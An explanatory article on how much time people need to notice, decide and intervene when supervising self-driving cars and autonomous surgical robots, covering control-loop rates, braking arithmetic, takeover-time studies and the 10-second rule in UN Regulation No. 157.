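# Time constraints on human supervision of autonomous physical systems

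## What must happen before a person can stop a machine in time?

In human supervision of autonomous physical systems, a machine moves under its own control while a person watches it or waits nearby as a safeguard, ready to step in when something goes wrong. Examples include cars that steer themselves on motorways and experimental surgical robots that place stitches while a surgeon looks on. While the machine keeps moving, the person must notice the problem, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out before the damage occurs.

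### The control loop and the person's place in it

Every autonomous machine runs a control loop, a repeated cycle in which it senses, computes and moves. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. A radar measures the gap, a computer compares it with the gap the driver chose, and the car brakes or accelerates a little without anyone approving the correction. The radar then measures the gap again.

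A person can be inside this loop, like a driver with hands on the wheel or a surgeon whose hand movements a robot copies. A person can also watch the loop from outside with the power to override it, which engineers often call being "on the loop". Or the person can be absent, like a passenger asleep in the back or a driver who is reading messages when they should be watching. This is usually called being "out of the loop", although Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found no consensus on what the phrase means and proposed their own definition. A driver can go from watching to absent by glancing down, but getting back takes longer because the traffic has changed in the meantime.

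### Supervisory control

The theory of supervisory control comes largely from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, including systems that did part of the work themselves. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) then gave a strict definition, in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and motors. It also allowed a looser sense, in which the computer only translates a command into detailed actions and does not react to what happens next. The difference matters for timing because a machine of the strict kind keeps correcting itself while its supervisor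 thinks.

Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. In their simplest example, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in as the doors close and presses the "door open" button, and a relay carries out the command. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) says that instructions to more capable machines are usually goals and constraints, often written as if-then rules, which the machine carries out using its own sensors. It lists six stages of development, the last of which is one person supervising several machines at once.

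This arrangement frees the person from making fast corrections, but it also hides those corrections. As Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out, a supervisor cannot be aware of everything in a complex system, and the separation between layers that makes normal running efficient can make the system's state very hard to assess when something is abnormal, which is when the supervisor has to intervene.

### Levels of autonomy in cars and in surgery

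Two scales describe how much of the work the machine does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the standard vocabulary for cars. Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed a parallel scale for surgical and other medical robots in *Medical robotics* (2017) because none existed.

| Level | Cars (SAE International) | Medical robots (Yang and colleagues) |
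|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation: the driver does all the sustained driving | No autonomy: the robot follows the user's commands |
| 1 | Driver assistance: the car steers or controls its speed, not both | Robot assistance: the robot guides or restrains, and the person keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Partial automation: the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout | Task autonomy: the robot performs a task that a person starts |
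| 3 | Conditional automation: the car drives and watches the road, and a person takes over when asked | Conditional autonomy: the robot generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one |
| 4 | High automation: the car drives within set conditions and handles its own failures | High autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | Full automation: the car copes with any road a typical driver could manage | Full autonomy: the robot needs no human |

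A motorway feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a steady distance from the traffic ahead is Level 2. Under the UN rules for driver control assistance systems, the driver stays responsible for the vehicle and must monitor it and its surroundings at all times.

A Level 3 feature driving a car through a motorway traffic jam might reach a crash scene it cannot handle and issue a takeover request, the signal that a person must resume control. According to SAE International, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The time budget is the interval between the request and the point at which the machine can no longer handle the situation. The person need not watch the road but must be "receptive", which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm go off without having monitored it.

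Waymo's driverless taxis are the Level 4 example. If one cannot continue, it must reach a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, without anyone taking over. It may still receive remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice while the car continues to drive itself.

In surgery, a remotely operated robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements is Level 0. Level 1 includes virtual fixtures, which are software boundaries that guide a tool or keep it out of a region while the surgeon moves it. At Level 2, the surgeon marks where a running suture should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon monitors and intervenes as needed. Yang and colleagues distinguished Level 2 from Level 1 by the person's control, which is discrete rather than continuous. Their Level 3 example was an artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts by itself. For Level 4, they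 imagined a robotic junior surgeon operating under a senior surgeon, and they considered Level 5 science fiction.

Surgical practice is still near the bottom of this scale. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, mostly by steering the camera. All the evaluations used simulations, artificial models or tissue outside a living body.

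The same level number can involve different time pressure for cars and surgical robots. A person in a Level 3 car may have to act within seconds of a request to take over, while a person supervising a Level 3 surgical robot can make their main decision, approving the strategy, before the robot moves.

The driving levels also reflect what a manufacturer intends, which may differ from what people do. In SAE International's example, a person who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car still has the role of standing by. Likewise, a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver must supervise it and intervene.

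### The central inequality

Whatever the level, a person can prevent a particular harm only if the following holds:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to move + link delay + machine response time < time to harm**

Time to harm runs from the moment a hazard can first be noticed until the damage occurs, and every step needed to stop the machine has to fit within it. A driver has to see a stationary lorry, realise that the car is not slowing for it, choose between braking and swerving, and get a foot to the pedal. The link delay between person and machine is close to zero for someone in the car. For a distant operator it is the round-trip latency, because the picture has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. After the command arrives, the machine still needs time to respond, for example to build up brake pressure and lose speed.

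The response deadline is the latest moment at which a person's action can still help. It is calculated by subtracting the time the command takes to reach the machine and the time the machine takes to respond from the time to harm. The deadline always falls before the harm, sometimes well before, so a driver may still see an obstacle ahead when it is already too late to stop.

The share of the available time taken up by stopping varies between machines. If a surgical instrument moves at 10 millimetres per second towards a blood vessel 3 millimetres away, it will reach the vessel in 0.3 seconds. A light, slow arm can stop within a small fraction of that distance, so the surgeon has almost all of the 0.3 seconds to react, though this is still very short. The driver of a fast car has longer, but braking takes up much of that time.

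Meeting the deadline is necessary but may not be enough. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query on whether the bus had active signals. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that an agent in Michigan answered "No" and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The car had already stopped when it sent the query, so the wrong answer cannot be explained by the car getting closer to the bus.

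### A braking example

Take a car travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, with a driver who needs *t* seconds to respond. During the response the car covers a distance of *vt*. Once the brakes bite, with deceleration *a*, it needs a further *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The distance at which the obstacle first becomes visible must be at least the sum of the two. Dividing by *v* turns distance into time:

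**time visible ≥ *t* + *v*/(2*a*)**

"Time visible" is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle if it never slowed, which is the time to harm. The term *v*/(2*a*) is half the braking time, because a car that brakes evenly to a stop averages half its starting speed.

At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), a vehicle braking hard at 7 m/s² needs about 70 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in about 2.2 seconds without braking (*v*/(2*a*)). If an obstacle comes into view 5 seconds ahead at that speed, the driver has about 2.8 seconds to start braking. If it comes into view only 2 seconds ahead, it is 63 metres away, and braking cannot prevent a collision even if it starts immediately.

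A person or an automatic brake that cannot stop the car in time can still make the crash less severe by braking sooner. In the 2-second case, the car would hit the obstacle at about 23 mph with an instant response and at about 52 mph with a response time of one second.

The time left to respond depends on speed and the road surface. Halving the speed to 35 mph puts an obstacle that comes into view at the same distance 10 seconds away instead of 5, and also reduces the time needed for braking to only 1.1 of those seconds, so the driver has nearly 9 seconds to respond. At 70 mph on a slippery road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the 5-second view leaves about 1.1 seconds.

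### When the driver can steer

To steer around an obstacle, the car doesn't have to lose speed, only move sideways by some distance *w*. With a steady sideways acceleration *s*, that takes roughly √(2*w*/*s*) seconds, regardless of forward speed. Moving 2 metres at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds. The obstacle that was visible for 2 seconds, too late to brake for, therefore leaves about 1.1 seconds to respond by steering. With these figures, steering needs less time than braking above roughly 28 mph and more below it.

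This estimate is generous because it assumes that the sideways force arrives at once, the tyres hold and there is an empty space to move into. At the end of the manoeuvre the car is also travelling sideways at about 4.5 m/s, and the driver has to stop that motion without leaving the road. Steering can also add time to the human side of the inequality, since the driver must know what is in the next lane. A driver who has been watching may already know, but one who has just looked up has to check, which may use up the time that steering saved.

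### Two ways for supervision to fail

Sometimes no human could meet the deadline, as when a driver who can only brake faces the 2-second obstacle. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 feature driving in a high-speed convoy with small gaps. If a person asks to drive, the feature may delay handing over until the car has left the convoy, because people may not be able to drive safely that close together. Paying more attention would not help the supervisor in such cases. Either the supervisor must have more time, through lower speed or earlier detection, or the machine must act without waiting.

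In other cases, a person misses a deadline they might have met if they had been paying attention. For example, a driver who has 2.8 seconds to respond may spend all of them looking at a phone. The review *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019) treats this as a problem of sustained attention and sorts the proposed remedies into six areas, the first of which is to avoid giving drivers the supervisory role at all.

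Deciding whether a missed deadline is the fault of the supervisor or the design requires a standard for what to expect of a person, and the choice of standard can settle the answer. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, uses "a competent and careful human driver" as a benchmark for the machine, in the text that Lexploria reproduces. The phrase is ambiguous when applied to a supervisor, because a careful driver who has been steering all along may need a different amount of time from one who has watched the car steer itself without incident for an hour. If most people's attention drifts while supervising, a deadline that only the fully alert can meet is partly a fault of the design.

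Both failures can also occur in one crash. A driver may have been looking away from an obstacle that even an attentive driver could not have avoided. Knowing that the driver was distracted is therefore not enough to conclude that attention would have prevented the collision. An investigator also has to work out the response deadline and compare it with the time an attentive person would have needed.

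## How fast do the control loops run, and where can a person act in them?

How quickly a person must respond depends on which part of the machine has gone wrong. A self-driving car or a surgical robot runs several layered control loops. The top layer chooses a task, such as taking the next exit or tying a knot. Below that, perception and planning turn camera images into a path, a tracking controller keeps the machine on the path, and motor controllers set the current in each motor. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe the lower part as a cascade, in which each loop's output is the target for a faster loop beneath it. The top layer may change its output every few seconds, and the bottom layer tens of thousands of times a second.

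### The layers of a surgical robot

The da Vinci robots in hospitals run proprietary software, so the figures here come from research systems. One of these is the da Vinci Research Kit, a set of open electronics and software that laboratories fit to retired da Vinci arms. *dVRK-Si* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that measures and adjusts the current in each motor 72,000 times a second. Above that loop, a computer compares each joint's position with its target 1,500 times a second. *Software Architecture of the da Vinci Research Kit* (Chen, Deguet and colleagues) reports that the older version of the kit runs joint control 3,000 times a second and the layer above it 1,000 times a second. That upper layer works out how the joints must move to put the instrument where the surgeon wants it.

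Force feedback, where a motorised handle pushes back on the surgeon's hand to convey contact at the instrument tip, also typically uses loops of about 1 kHz. To imitate a hard surface, the handle has to push back strongly as soon as the hand reaches the surface. If the push comes late, the hand has already gone too deep and the handle pushes too hard, so the surface buzzes instead of feeling solid.

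*An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose industrial arm whose control step repeats about 500 times a second. A separate program runs a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements, usually after training on recorded demonstrations. A safety controller checks the policy's commands before the arm receives them.

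These policies issue commands much more slowly than the motor loops run. Zhang and Deng put the usual range at 5 to 50 Hz. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, ran a policy at 5 Hz to remove the appendix from live rabbits. The network took only about 24 of the 200 milliseconds in each cycle. The arm was slower. After a sudden change in command, it did not respond for 85 milliseconds, then moved gradually, completing about two-thirds of the change in another 205 milliseconds.

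Many policies also plan a short sequence of movements, called a chunk, from a single observation of the scene. Chunks of 0.5 to 2 seconds are typical, according to Zhang and Deng, and the policy does not react to anything new during the part of the chunk that the robot carries out. If tissue shifts in that time, only the joint controllers respond, and they hold the planned position even if it is no longer right. Replanning more often can increase errors. When Yee and colleagues made their policy replan after every movement instead of every third one, the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 millimetres from its entry point rose from 19% to 69%, with 16 runs per setting.

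In robotic surgery, the choice of task changes on a scale of seconds. In *MIDAS*, Weerasinghe, Roodabeh and colleagues (2026) recorded trainee surgeons stitching hernia models with a da Vinci Xi. Aiming the needle took 3.6 seconds on average and pulling the thread took 13.1 seconds, though both times varied widely. Automated task selection can run at a similar pace. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an upper network to issue plain-language instructions about every 3 seconds and a lower network to turn them into movement. The system completed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, without human intervention.

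### The layers of a car

Driving software has a similar structure. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Autoware, an open-source driving system in which a mission planner picks the route and a motion planner computes a path and speeds that keep the risk of collision low. Separate controllers for steering and speed then follow that plan.

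The lower control layers of a car run more slowly than those of a surgical robot. The miniature car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) corrects its wheel speed every 10 milliseconds. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same interval for path tracking on a real vehicle. The driving system in *Beyond Planning* (2026) must finish each cycle within 50 milliseconds. Perception takes about 16 milliseconds of that, and the fast part of the controller takes less than half a millisecond.

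Planning times vary far more. The planner in *SWIFT* (2026) takes about 110 milliseconds on its fast path and about 940 milliseconds to update its picture of the world. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* tested a learned planner, DriveVA, whose plans were ready a median of 1.5 seconds after the camera frame they relied on. In that time, the test vehicle, limited to 1.5 metres per second, could travel about 2.3 metres, while a car at 70 mph would travel about 47 metres.

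A fast tracking loop can partly make up for a slow planner, because it follows the latest plan using the car's current position. In tests in *Beyond Planning*, perception results arrived only five times a second. The car failed to drive properly when it held each command until the next one arrived, but drove nearly as well as before when the fast controller kept correcting in between. The controller only keeps the car on its planned path, so it can't respond to a pedestrian who steps out after the camera frame used for that plan.

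A high update rate also doesn't guarantee a quick response. The miniature car's 100 Hz loop took about half a second to bring the car to 90% of a new speed. That half-second matters more to a response deadline than the 10 milliseconds between corrections.

### How quickly a person responds

The human body also has fast control loops. When something suddenly stretches a muscle, the spinal reflex responds in about 30 milliseconds, and a further response through the brain's cortex follows 20 to 30 milliseconds later, according to Zhang and Deng. Fingers tighten on a slipping object within about 75 milliseconds. These reflexes help a driver gripping the wheel or a surgeon holding an instrument, but not someone watching a robot on a screen, because they start with a pull or a slip that the person feels.

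A watcher has to rely on a deliberate response. The quickest is a prepared movement in response to an expected signal, like pressing a button when a lamp lights. The time this takes, called simple reaction time, is usually about 0.15 to 0.3 seconds, and is shorter for sounds than for lights. In 0.2 seconds, a joint controller running at 1.5 kHz makes 300 corrections and a policy running at 5 Hz issues one command.

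Simple reaction time is a lower limit for a supervisor, because it leaves out the time needed to understand and decide.

### The crossover model

The aerospace engineer Duane McRuer developed the standard description of a person who continuously corrects a machine. His crossover model dates from the 1960s and treats the person as a controller with a delay. As *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) explains it, pilots behave in such a way that pilot and aircraft together follow a simple rule:

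**Y_h · Y_p ≈ ω_c · e^(−τs) / s**

*Y_h* stands for the pilot's response and *Y_p* for the aircraft's. The term 1/*s* means that corrections add up over time, and e^(−τs) means that each one arrives *τ* seconds late. This effective delay includes signal travel time and the lag of nerves and muscles. The rule holds near the crossover frequency *ω_c*, which roughly marks the fastest disturbances the pilot can still correct. A pilot has to control a sluggish aircraft differently from a responsive one to produce the same overall behaviour.

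*Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) describes the crossover model's two main parameters as a gain *K*, which measures how strongly the person corrects, and the delay *τ*. It adds that models of this type mainly represent control behaviour, not the physiology or psychology behind it. The model can therefore describe an attentive person who is already controlling the machine, but it cannot predict how long a distracted person takes to start.

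### Why delay limits control

For an error *x*, such as the distance of an instrument from its target, the same rule becomes the simplest correcting loop with a delay:

**dx/dt = −K · x(t − τ)**

The person moves the instrument back at a speed proportional to the error *τ* seconds earlier. With *K* = 4 per second, an error of 10 millimetres produces a return speed of 40 millimetres per second.

The error dies away only if *K* multiplied by *τ* is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At that limit, the error swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. An error that varies as cos(*ωt*) satisfies the equation if the delay is a quarter of a cycle (*ωτ* = π/2) and *K* equals *ω*, which together give *Kτ* = π/2. *K* must therefore stay below about 6.3 per second with a delay of 0.25 seconds, and below about 3.1 per second with a delay of 0.5 seconds.

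Suppose an instrument has been sitting 10 millimetres to the left of its target, and a person with a delay of 0.25 seconds starts to correct it. With *K* = 4, the instrument overshoots by 5 millimetres to the right, then by about 2.4 to the left, and eventually settles. With *K* = 8, it reaches the target in 0.125 seconds, but the person is still responding to the 10-millimetre error and pushes it 15 millimetres to the right. The next correction carries it about 21 millimetres to the left. The error grows because the person is correcting strongly for where the instrument was 0.25 seconds earlier. For the instrument to settle without overshooting, the person would have to keep *K* below about 1.5.

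Delay in the machine also lowers the limit on *K*. In *DASH* (2026), a surgical research robot followed the operator's hand after about 20 milliseconds, compared with 156 milliseconds reported for an earlier system. Adding a human delay of 0.25 seconds to these figures gives limits of about 5.8 and 3.9, respectively. Network delay in remote operation also reduces the limit, and *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) notes that even 50 milliseconds can affect a surgeon's performance.

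The calculation also explains why the lower layers have to be fast. A loop with a 1-millisecond delay has a limit of about 1,570 per second, 250 times the limit for a person with a 0.25-second delay. A joint that must hold its position firmly, or a handle that must feel like a hard surface, needs the strong corrections that such a short delay allows.

Delay can also degrade learned policies. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm that moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, of which the network's computation took 5. When the experimenters raised the computation time to 60 milliseconds, the arm became jittery and performed much worse. In simulated driving, the *SWIFT* planner succeeded on about 52% of routes with a delay of 100 milliseconds. With a delay of 1 second, it succeeded on only one of 220 routes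 in one test run. Delay may not explain the whole drop, because the planner in that test also made only one decision per second.

People can drive and operate despite delays of this size because they anticipate. A driver who sees a bend starts turning before the car drifts. The equation describes only the correction of errors that have already appeared. A supervisor who steps in after a surprise has had little chance to anticipate, so the equation fits the first moments of an intervention better than it fits ordinary driving.

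### Which layers can a person supervise?

Human supervision may still be possible, because most hazards develop far more slowly than the motor control loops run. A driver using adaptive cruise control can ignore thousands of small corrections and still notice that the car is not slowing for a queue of traffic. Whether the person can respond in time depends on the control layer where the error starts and on how soon it becomes visible.

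| Layer | Time between updates in these systems | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 0.014 to 10 ms | Set limits beforehand, but not correct errors as they happen |
| Trajectory tracking | 1 to 10 ms | Stop the machine if its movement looks wrong |
| Perception and planning | 20 ms to about 1 s | Stop or take over, if the error shows early enough |
| Choice of task | Several seconds or longer | Choose, approve or change the task |

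A motor fault can cause damage before a person starts to move. The controller in the rabbit experiments limited instrument speed to 50 millimetres per second, but an instrument at that speed still travels 12.5 millimetres in 0.25 seconds, so protection at this level has to be automatic. The electronics that Xu and colleagues describe shut off a motor when its current deviates from the target, and shut off all the motors if the computer stops communicating in time.

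When tracking goes wrong, for example because a car starts to weave, a person who tries to correct it by hand is subject to the limit on *K*. A stop command also arrives late, but it is a single action that needs no further adjustment, so it cannot cause the growing swings in the example above. The machine can also stop applying force automatically when commands cease. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (Varga, Fritz and colleagues, 2026) describes a force-feedback system in which a timer sets the force on the operator's handle to zero after half a second without a command. Half a second is 500 cycles of a 1 kHz loop, so even this automatic response is slow by the standards of motor control.

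A person may sometimes react faster than the machine can plan. With a planner like DriveVA, a driver who sees a pedestrian step out could begin to brake before the planner finishes its first plan that includes the pedestrian, but only if the driver is already watching. A planning error can also be invisible until the machine acts on it. When a surgical policy commits to a chunk of actions, for example, the surgeon sees the movement without knowing what comes next.

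People have time for judgement mainly at the level of tasks. In the experiments by Yee and colleagues, the surgeon pressed a key to tell the policy which phase the operation was in, and could take back control at any moment. The surgeon's input mattered because the automatic phase recognition agreed with the surgeon only about a quarter of the time. The policy completed three of the four operations, in 15 to 34 seconds each. The machine handled faster checks, allowing cutting current only if the instrument's jaw was closed and several other conditions held, including an interlock that the operator controlled. In the fourth animal, an automatic joint limit stopped the arm before the policy could act.

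A person can also direct suturing at this level without slowing it much. In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared an automatic task selector with a person who chose each step, using the same low-level policy. With their best policy, the automatic version completed three of ten stitches without help between steps and the human-directed version completed two of ten, a difference too small to show that either is better. Average times were about 180 seconds for the automatic version and 210 seconds for the human-directed one. In both versions, a person had marked in advance where the needle should enter and leave.

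*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who shares low-level controls with a pavement delivery robot has to work at the machine's pace. Its system let operators type an instruction, draw a path or indicate a direction instead, and reduced the frequency of takeovers by more than 44%. Spoken instructions could serve a similar purpose in surgery. The upper network in *SRT-H* produces corrections such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and the project page argues that people should be able to give such corrections by voice. This suits a missed grasp that the robot can try again, but a surgeon who sees an instrument about to cut the wrong vessel needs to stop it.

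Fast loops can make a slow hazard harder to supervise by hiding it. Zhang and Deng point out that a position controller cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle. It pushes harder as the error grows, until something gives way or a limit trips. A surgeon watching a screen may see an instrument barely move while the force on the tissue rises. In a car, a controller that cancels a steering fault can keep the car centred in its lane until it can add no more steering. In both cases the hazard develops slowly enough for a person to respond, but the person sees it only near the end.

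## How long does a driver need to take back control, and do the rules allow enough?

When a Level 3 car encounters a situation it cannot handle, the person in the driver's seat must resume driving before the time budget runs out. Regulators have decided how long the car must wait for the driver to respond. The main evidence on whether that is long enough comes from well over a hundred experiments that measured takeover times.

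### How a takeover experiment works

In a typical experiment, a volunteer practises in a driving simulator for a few minutes. The simulated car then drives itself along a motorway while the volunteer plays a game on a tablet, reads or does a memory task. At a moment the experimenters have chosen, the car sounds an alarm because, for example, two crashed vehicles are blocking the lane. The volunteer has to look up, put the tablet down, move hands and feet to the controls, and brake or change lanes.

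The simulator records each stage of the takeover. Some researchers report when the driver's eyes reach the road or when the hands touch the wheel. Takeover time usually ends later, when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. If the car doesn't ask the driver to take over, takeover time starts when the hazard appears.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Only five used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage dangerous events, but drivers who know that nobody can get hurt may feel less need to hurry. Other features of the experiments probably make drivers faster than they would be on the road, because volunteers can often guess that something is about to go wrong and most of the studies tested the same people more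 than once. Drivers who had already taken over responded about a second faster the next time.

### What the experiments found

The studies produced 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so nothing forced them to act sooner. In another experiment, drivers who had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average.

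Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of one change better than a comparison between different laboratories.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
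| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Some takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

Urgency had one of the largest effects on takeover time. The mean was 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or the experimenters had told drivers to react as fast as they could. It was 3.95 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or drivers had at least 15 seconds to respond.

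A handheld device slows the driver mainly because the driver's arms have to move. In earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took longer to change posture than to perceive the request and think about it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that cars should not allow handheld activities where an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted screen could be safer.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even though reactions slow with age. Six studies compared groups as far apart as 20 and 70 years old. Zhang and colleagues suggested that older drivers may take over promptly out of caution, or may become less absorbed in other tasks. Few experiments have included people over 80.

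A later review from Athens agrees with only some of these findings. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis analysed 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving, according to NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. Takeover times were about 65% shorter with a takeover request than without one, a much larger effect than Zhang and colleagues found. The review also linked heavier traffic to shorter times and urgent requests to longer ones, both the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Traffic may make drivers more alert but also give them more to check, so its overall effect could depend on the scenario. The two reviews may have counted different things as urgent, since an alarm can sound urgent when there is plenty of time. Comparisons within single studies are stronger evidence on urgency, and they show that drivers with less time respond sooner.

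### The average hides the slow drivers

A budget of 3 or 4 seconds may be too short even though drivers take 2.72 seconds on average, because crashes depend on the slowest responses. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on time budgets and found that takeover times typically have a long tail, with a substantial minority of drivers needing much longer than average.

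Two of the experiments they list show how much the slowest responses matter. In one, young drivers talking on the phone had to take over urgently in dense traffic, and took 3.66 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.24 seconds). In the other, older drivers who were reading received a non-urgent request, and took 4.33 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.84 seconds). If the times in each group follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for response times, they spread out as follows.

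| Share of drivers who have responded | Young drivers, urgent request | Older drivers, request not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 s | 4.0 s |
| 95% | 6.0 s | 7.8 s |
| 99% | 7.5 s | 10.3 s |
| 99.9% | 9.6 s | 14.0 s |

A time budget equal to the mean takeover time would be too short for 43% of the young drivers and 42% of the older ones, and one equal to the median would be too short for half. The bottom rows of the table are extrapolations, because experiments with a few dozen people are too small to measure responses that occur one time in a thousand.

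The young drivers also needed time to brake. They were travelling at 120 km/h with a budget of 7 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s² uses about 2.4 seconds of that budget, so a driver who could only brake had to respond within 4.6 seconds. Under the lognormal assumption, about one in five would start braking too late to stop in time.

The slowest drivers may take even longer to regain control than studies report. Zhang and colleagues noted that published averages are too low because they leave out participants who never responded. They also noted that crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, so their analysis could not establish a safe time budget.

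### A hand on the wheel is not restored awareness

Drivers can put their hands on the wheel before they know what is happening. Liang and colleagues reported that the time drivers take to become physically ready changes little between scenarios, perhaps because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. They therefore measured takeover time up to the first conscious input, using the same thresholds of 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake travel. This still marks only the start of an action, so a driver who swerves into an occupied lane can pass the 2-degree threshold as quickly as one who has checked the mirror.

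Experiments most often give drivers 7 seconds to take back control. Gold and colleagues tested this limit in 2013 and found that drivers took over in 2.89 seconds on average but had a poor grasp of the situation.

In the Athens review, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and somewhat more crashes. The situations that demand a quick response are also the most dangerous, so this association does not show that responding quickly causes crashes. It does mean that shortening the average takeover time does not necessarily make a car safer.

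### Drivers with more time take more of it

Takeover time also depends on the time budget, which is how much time the car gives the driver to take over. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget, 2.05 with 4 seconds, 2.69 with 6 seconds and 3.04 with 7 seconds. In a 2024 experiment included in Liang and colleagues' review, the mean rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 with 11 seconds, then fell to 3.08 with 15 seconds. Other experiments found almost no change. Sekadakis and Yannis put the average increase at only 1.8% for each extra second of budget.

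Zhang and colleagues explained the pattern by distinguishing what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. A driver with time to spare can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before steering, so drivers who took 19.8 seconds with a 60-second countdown may not have needed that long. One second may not be enough in a real emergency, even though drivers responded that quickly to an expected stop sign.

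Data from real roads have the same problem. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The people in those cars were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so their times are weak evidence of how long an owner watching a film would need.

### How much time do researchers recommend?

Liang and colleagues listed 11 studies that recommended time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The average recommendation was 8.65 seconds, excluding one study that did not report takeover times. This consisted of about 2.65 seconds for the takeover and a 6-second buffer for the driver to stabilise the car and carry out a manoeuvre.

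This average is weak evidence for any particular time budget. In eight of the 11 studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so testing longer budgets might have led to a higher figure. The studies also used different standards. One aimed for takeovers that were both safe and efficient and recommended 10 seconds, while another found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

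Very long budgets have drawbacks too, because a driver who gets a request long before any problem is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore proposed an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need and adds a buffer. For example, if a camera detected that the driver was holding a tablet, the car could ask earlier.

This has two problems. The predicted takeover time depends partly on the time available, because drivers take over more slowly when they have longer to do it. The car also cannot warn of something it has not yet detected. To give a 10-second warning of a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h, the car must detect it from 361 metres away. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommended longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles ahead of new kinds of alarm.

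### The ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect on 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

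The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The text published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop. Meanwhile, the car must keep driving, though it may slow down, and must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must complete the stop on its own.

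Ten seconds is therefore a minimum wait, and it does not guarantee that the hazard is 10 seconds away. The required timing of the demand depends on what causes it:

- For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must ask early enough that it could still stop before reaching that point if the driver did nothing.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
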